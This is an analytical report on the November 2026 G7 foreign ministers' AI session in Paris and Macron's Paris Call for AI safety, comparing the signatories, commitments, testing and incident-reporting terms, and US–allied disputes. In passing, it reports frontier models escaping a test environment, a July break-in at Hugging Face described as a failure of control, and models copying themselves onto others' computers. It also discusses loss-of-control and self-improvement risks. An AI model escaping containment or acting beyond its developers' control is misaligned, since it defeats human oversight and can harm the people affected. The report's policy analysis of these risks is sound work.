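Jornal de Brasília's *G7 se réune em Paris com atenção voltada ao tom da delegação dos EUA* (2026) reported on 6 November that the Europeans wanted to judge Washington's tone on four fronts. Neither the headline nor the line below it mentions AI. After the first day, Boursorama reported that the ministers' tone was conciliatory but that they did not hide their disagreements, citing mainly doubt about the coming talks on Ukraine. These reports make it likely that the allies asked Rubio about AI, but they are not evidence of a quarrel about it.

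### The other members

All seven governments and the EU accepted the joint declaration, although AP had reported that France did not expect a joint communiqué. In the passage on AI, the ministers warned that malicious actors could use the technology for cyberattacks and other crimes, and called for more attention to security in how governments manage it, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026).

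**United Kingdom.** Miliband's name on the British copy of the G7 declaration shows that he endorsed the text, but the declaration is a collective statement and does not show what he said in the session. The prime minister made Britain's own plans for AI much clearer soon afterwards.

**Germany.** The German Federal Foreign Office emphasized peace and security in its preview, a focus close to Barrot's reason for raising AI. According to the ministry, Johann Wadephul spoke before he left about the value of frequent meetings and said that Germany used its membership of such groups "to safeguard European interests". AP quoted him on Ukraine. He did not mention AI in either quotation.

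**Japan.** Toshimitsu Motegi discussed "emerging technology" at his press conference, a term that can cover chips and quantum computers as well as AI. Japan had little reason to want a new institution that might compete with the Hiroshima framework.

**Canada.** Prime Minister Mark Carney had said more about AI than most G7 leaders. He said the June order against Anthropic showed the need to "build out and diversify", and that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers and like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

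That plan could conflict with Canada's proposed board for evaluating models. If middle powers build strong models of their own, the board will have more developers to check, including Canadian ones, and Canada will have to accept the same delays for its own companies that it now proposes mostly for American ones.

**Italy and the European Union.** Italy, France and Germany are subject to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. EU officials other than the High Representative are responsible for applying it. According to Chan, the European Commission presented plans in June to strengthen home-grown AI as part of an effort to rely less on foreign technology.

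### Who gets to restrict a model

The G7 Research Group contrasts an American "innovation-first" approach with a European "ethics first" one. It says the American approach relies on companies to regulate themselves and aims at American dominance, while the European approach favors heavy regulation to protect individual rights and limit risks. American officials would describe their position more favorably. Rubio argued that a government should understand a new technology before restricting it.

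The United States has restricted frontier models more abruptly than any European government, so the contrast, though real, is too simple. The clearest case came in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The analysis described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

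The EU moved in November 2025 to delay further parts of the AI Act. So the United States and its allies disagree more about who should decide on limits for frontier models than about whether anyone should limit them.

The allies worry that American models could harm them, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Washington could cut off their access to the models, as it did in June. Zach Meyers, research director at the Brussels think tank CERRE, told Chan that Europe, Canada and others "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access.

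The first worry is a reason for more restrictions and the second for fewer. Common rules could help with both if they set out in advance when a government may withdraw a model, how much notice it must give, and which hospitals, banks or security teams can keep using it in the meantime. The other members would probably gain most from such rules, but Washington has the least reason to agree to them because it would lose some of its freedom to act in an emergency.

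The American approach has a practical advantage. The US government has authority over most of the leading developers and can stop a dangerous release in a day, while an international board would have to reach a decision and then ask Washington to enforce it. But the American officials who make that decision answer only to Americans, and in June they cut off people in allied countries who had done nothing wrong.

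A common standard would give those people some protection, but it would probably be weak and take a long time to agree on. For the next few years, the allies can more realistically aim for early warning and some assurance of continued access than for a veto over American models.

One concrete sign of the division came on the day of the session, when France and Canada signed the Paris Call and the United States did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The Élysée published the text that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Governments decline to sign texts for many reasons, so this doesn't show that Rubio opposed the Call's contents when he met the other ministers.

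### The British proposal of 30 November

Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported on the evening of 9 November that, after a meeting organised by Macron, Britain wanted to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency. The report is about Macron's meeting, so it does not show that Miliband raised the plan with the foreign ministers.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact would cover four subjects:

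- human oversight of AI
- disclosure of risks and incidents
- independent checks
- beneficial use

Burnham warned about using AI to do AI research. If models design and train their successors with little human help, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to find its faults before it starts work on the next. Barrot's examples from the summer, in which models got out of a test environment, involved a more immediate loss of control. Both are reasons for independent checks, but a check on self-improvement would have to happen inside the developer's laboratory, long before any public release.

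Governments could easily agree that humans should keep control of AI and still disagree about what they had promised. Human control might mean that a person approves every important action, which would take a lot of work when AI agents carry out thousands of steps. It might only mean that somebody can switch the system off, which takes much less work but is of little use if nobody notices a problem in time. For self-improvement, it might mean that people have to approve each new training run. The compact will be much more useful if Britain can get countries to choose among these meanings.

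The G20 has a clear advantage over the G7 for this purpose because both the United States and China belong to it. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, three of the five guests in Paris, are also members. Egypt is not, but it is linked to the group through the African Union, which is a member. Ukraine has no such link to the G20, which includes Russia.

That wider membership will also make agreement harder. The G20 works by consensus, and its foreign ministers reached little of it on any major global issue, according to Lee, when Rubio hosted them in Atlanta just over a week before the Paris session. Britain would need the consent of the American government, which puts innovation first, and of the Chinese government, which has taken no part in the G7's discussions. A compact that both accept would probably have to leave most enforcement to national governments.

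Burnham also said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. This order would spare British companies rules that their foreign competitors can ignore. But if the G20 talks stall, Britain could go years without such a law, and it will find it harder to persuade other countries to accept independent checks that it has not yet required at home.

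## The joint declaration and the Paris Call

The G7 foreign ministers' joint declaration covers their whole two-day meeting and has a short passage on AI. The Paris Call deals only with AI, and President Macron launched it at a separate meeting on the day of the AI session. The two are easy to confuse, partly because two governments' copies of the Call have "declaration" in their titles: the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), published a day later, is a separate text about AI and children.

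### Who issued the joint declaration

The seven foreign ministers and the EU's High Representative issued the G7 declaration. The five invited governments were not among its authors, so it is not evidence of what their ministers thought. The G7 included guests in one project, a network of ports to fight drug smuggling, which it launched with Brazil and South Korea. 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes that network but no similar project on AI.

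The ministers were far from certain to agree on any text. France had not expected a joint communiqué, and the G7 leaders had failed to approve one the year before. In March the foreign ministers had issued a statement about the war in Iran, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. *G7 promises to support Ukraine, sanction Russia in joint declaration* (Leali, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a text on Ukraine in June after the leaders "unexpectedly converged" on backing Kyiv. In November the ministers agreed on a text with 17 headings, from Haiti to satellites. This was an achievement, though they had also agreed on a wide-ranging statement at Niagara in 2025.

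Both sides seem to have gained something. The ministers supported "US-led efforts" to make peace in Ukraine and stressed the importance of the American military's work in the Strait of Hormuz, but also wrote that Europeans must take part in negotiations on Europe's future security. The AI passage needed American consent too, so it shows roughly how much Washington was willing to agree to on AI.

### The passage on frontier models

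"Frontier models" is the sixteenth heading, between satellites and economic security. The fullest account of the passage is a two-sentence summary by 日本時事新聞, which translated the English text into Japanese, so the wording here is approximate. This is the first G7 ministerial text of 2026 to include the heading, as the digital ministers avoided the word "frontier" in May. The heading also makes it more likely that the foreign ministers' session was about the most capable models, which the Arabic version of the Saudi readout had left in doubt.

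The ministers acknowledged that these models offer scientific and economic opportunities. They warned that malicious actors, including states, could use them for cyberattacks and crime, or to acquire or improve chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities.

The warning is broader than the one the digital ministers issued in May, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in English. The foreign ministers added nuclear and explosive capabilities, ordinary crime and an explicit reference to states. The reference to states fits their job, because police can arrest a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank's systems, but the response to a foreign government that does so is usually diplomatic and may include sanctions. The ministers did not say which states they meant. Elsewhere, they criticised China by name over its support for Russia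 and its activity near Taiwan.

According to Haberler, the passage also calls for stronger security in how governments manage AI. The only specific follow-up in either summary is to continue discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels. The voluntary reports that companies submit under the Hiroshima process give governments no obvious way to respond when a hostile state misuses a model.

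Neither summary mentions testing before release, a system for reporting incidents or the high-level group that the digital ministers had considered in October. They also don't mention the new form of coordination among foreign ministers that Jean-Noël Barrot wanted. The summaries are short and may leave things out, but both would probably have reported a decision to create a new body, since it would have been the main news in the passage.

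The ministers were more specific about satellites than about AI, encouraging cooperation on sharing information about accidents and on exercises to practise restoring service. Frontier AI could use much the same arrangements. The G7 evidently could have written similar language for AI, but either did not want it or could not agree on it.

Both summaries also describe only people misusing AI. Neither mentions a model acting outside its developer's control, although Barrot had based his case for involving foreign ministers on such accidents. The chair's statement in October listed loss of control, as 春夏冬 reported, but the other members did not have to adopt that statement. The May declaration, which the United States did adopt, mentioned design flaws but not loss of control.

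This pattern suggests that the US government finds warnings about misuse easier to accept than warnings about loss of control. To prevent misuse, it already uses export controls to keep models away from dangerous customers. Warnings about loss of control, however, give other countries a reason to ask what happens inside American laboratories. No account of the negotiations is public, so another member could have been the one that objected.

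### Macron's meeting at the Élysée

Macron launched the Paris Call on Monday 9 November at a meeting with about 50 participants, some in Paris and others online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, opened the same day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft joined by video.

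The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part alongside Macron. The German news agency dpa gives this list in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), citing the Élysée. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD also took part. The list includes no EU official and nobody from Germany, Italy or the five countries that France had invited to the foreign ministers' meeting.

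There is no evidence of a formal link between this meeting and the AI session. They had different hosts and mostly different participants. Heads of government and chief executives signed the Call, while foreign ministers agreed on the declaration. The French presidency described its event simply as a meeting on "IA et sécurité" in the title of a communiqué listed beside the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

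The Élysée text of the Call names several earlier initiatives as its groundwork, including the Hiroshima process, the leaders' AI meeting at Évian and the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September, but not the foreign ministers' session. France presumably chose the date knowing that both events would draw attention to AI, but a government could take part in either without accepting the results of the other.

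The Call also cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". This is probably the 21 September declaration on keeping AI under human control, which France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. If so, Macron was building on a text he had declined to join seven weeks earlier.

### Who signed the Call

Two of the signatory governments published different lists. The Canadian list has six countries and the Dutch one has nine.

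| Participant in the AI session, or invited to it | Canadian list | Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| France | Signed | Signed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Japan | Not listed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Not listed | Signed |
| Germany, Italy, United States | Not listed | Not listed |
| European Union | Not listed | Not listed |
| Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Ukraine | Not listed | Not listed |

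Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both lists, and Sierra Leone is only on the Dutch one.

The shorter list is probably the correct one for the launch. It matches dpa's report, and Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, several hours after the Dutch page appeared. The nine countries on the Dutch page are France and the eight whose leaders took part in the meeting, so an official may have copied the attendance list. But the Prime Minister of Canada noted that the Call was open to new endorsements and that the list "is being updated", so Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom could have joined soon afterwards. The shorter list includes two of the seven G7 governments, and the longer list includes four.

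The five guests' absence is weak evidence of their views, because the signatories were heads of state and government and none of the five countries' leaders is known to have attended the meeting. Still, without them the Call did little to meet the Egyptian foreign minister's request for a wider say in AI governance, since Bahrain was the only Arab country that took part and Sierra Leone the only African one.

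Ten companies are on the Canadian list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI. Six of the ten are the Canadian, European and Japanese firms that attended the leaders' lunch in Évian, so Macron seems to have recruited partly from the G7's guest list. German, Italian and British companies signed a text that the German and Italian governments, and perhaps the British government, had not signed.

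Four civil society organisations also signed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada: LawZero (led by Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign policy institute Ifri.

The number of companies that signed makes the Call look a little stronger than it is. Of these, OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models, but Synthesia mainly makes video presenters and Black Forest Labs mainly makes image generators. Google, which also builds frontier models, did not sign, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been at Évian. Meta and the Chinese and American governments did not sign either.

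The American position could change. The United States also stayed out of an earlier Paris Call, on cybersecurity, when Macron launched it in 2018, but joined three years later under another president.

Macron wrote that day that he had obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and responsibility for developers. This was an overstatement, since at least one participating government did not sign.

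### Outside testing

The signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The risks they name are misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as growing autonomy, misalignment and loss of control. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If two developers ran the same test under the same conditions, a government that cannot test frontier models itself, such as Sierra Leone's, could compare the results without access to either model. But some of the most important findings would stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help somebody build one. The Call does not specify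 who decides what is sensitive.

There are two promises about outside testing, one stronger than the other. In the general one, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. This adds little in a country that has no such standards for frontier models.

The promise specific to developers is weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Some flexibility is reasonable, because a small update to a chatbot does not need the same scrutiny as a model that can find flaws in banking software, and an evaluator with deep access to a model could leak it. But the Call lets developers judge what is appropriate, so a company that allows an outside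 group to test a model for a few days before release could plausibly argue that it already complies.

### Shutdown, open models and liability

Developers commit more firmly to mechanisms that can restrict, pause or stop the operation of models "within their control, including during training and internal use". A commitment that applied only once a model was released would not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face.

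The words "within their control" exclude some difficult cases, such as downloaded models and any copy that a model has placed on somebody else's computers.

In the Call, developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards from downloadable models, for example by "abliteration", which alters a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety, and they promise no particular safeguard. This is unsurprising, since Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have released open models and Hugging Face distributes them.

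Governments "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but the Call does not propose how those laws should assign responsibility. If an American model shut down a Norwegian hospital, for example, the hospital would want to know whether it could sue the developer, the customer who ran the model or both, and in which country.

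### Alerts about serious incidents

The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detailed wording is softer and they have not built a warning system. They recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and early signs of serious harm. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

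The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the Call because both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed it. The break-in would almost certainly count as a serious failure of control, and the Call covers warnings between companies as well as between companies and governments. But the Call leaves open the same practical questions as the digital ministers' October statement, including how soon OpenAI would have to report such an accident and to whom. Hugging Face would still depend on OpenAI's goodwill or existing law for a warning.

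The governments' clearest promise is to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report concerns about systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. This could matter more than the softer language on alerts, because an outside government may not learn of a problem until someone inside the company reports it. A signatory government can protect people within its own jurisdiction, but most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, which did not sign.

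### The missing deadlines and limits

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also pointed out that it has no shared risk limits. A shared limit would be a level of danger at which every developer had to stop or add protections. For example, companies might agree not to release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Without such a limit, two companies could get the same alarming test result, make opposite decisions, and both claim to follow the Call.

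The Call has no deadlines either. The signatories commit "today" to establishing a framework, but they set no date for publishing the first evaluations, opening the repository or reviewing progress. The Call also sets no penalties for breaking its promises.

The Frontier Safety Commitments, which the Paris Call cites, set a stronger precedent. Companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments set a deadline but no common limits, because each company chose its own. Google and Meta signed in Seoul but did not join the Paris Call in November 2026.

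No signatory is known to have answered CeSIA's criticism directly. Macron argued publicly that AI was advancing very fast, that it posed "real risks to our collective security" and that everyone had to act together.

A better defence is that common limits require common measurements, so it makes sense to agree on tests first. If one laboratory tests a model for an afternoon and another lets experts probe it for a month, the same limit will mean different things in each. The Call also got competing companies and several governments to agree to the same text, which covers even models that the public never sees. But the need for common tests explains the lack of limits much better than the lack of dates. The signatories could have set a deadline for the first comparable test results before agreeing on an acceptable level of risk.

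The wording on verification, meaning checks on whether parties keep their promises, is also thin. The Élysée and Dutch copies list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy leaves the word out. The difference has little practical effect because no version creates a body to check compliance.

### How the texts compare

| | Joint declaration, passage on AI | Paris Call |
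|---|---|---|
| Authors | Seven foreign ministers and the EU High Representative | Leaders of at least six countries, about ten companies and four civil society groups |
| Risks named | Misuse by states and others for cyberattacks, crime and weapons, going by the summaries | Misuse, growing autonomy, misalignment, loss of control and removal of safeguards |
| Duties | Continue discussions | Common evaluations, disclosure, outside testing "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms and channels for whistleblowers |
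| Deadlines | None reported | None |
| Follow-up | Hiroshima AI Process and other channels | New signatures and a possible cooperation mechanism |

Both texts rely on political promises. The declaration's advantage is that the United States accepted it. The Call commits its signatories to much more, but they do not include the American government. Three large American companies signed it anyway. Their promises could matter more in practice than those of most of the governments, since the companies control the models, but an order from Washington could prevent them from sharing something they had promised to share.

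On international security, the AI session's first theme, the declaration is slightly more direct than the Call because the ministers included states among those who might misuse AI. The Call covers the same weapons but doesn't mention hostile governments. It also doesn't address autonomous weapons or how frontier models could change the balance of power, and neither subject appears in the summaries of the declaration.

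The Call is much more useful on coordination, the second theme. It identifies what governments and companies would need to share and notes that they need common categories for incidents. The foreign ministers sent the subject back to an existing process. France could now try to bring some of the Call's ideas into the G7, but it would need the agreement of the American government, which heard them at the Élysée and did not sign the Call.

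Both texts pair safety with the benefits of AI, as the third theme suggested. The Call offers companies a "predictable regulatory framework" and more legal certainty, but it does less for countries that fear losing access to American models. Its signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", yet no government promises to give notice before ordering a developer to cut off foreign users. The shutdown mechanisms that developers promise could make such an order easier to carry out.
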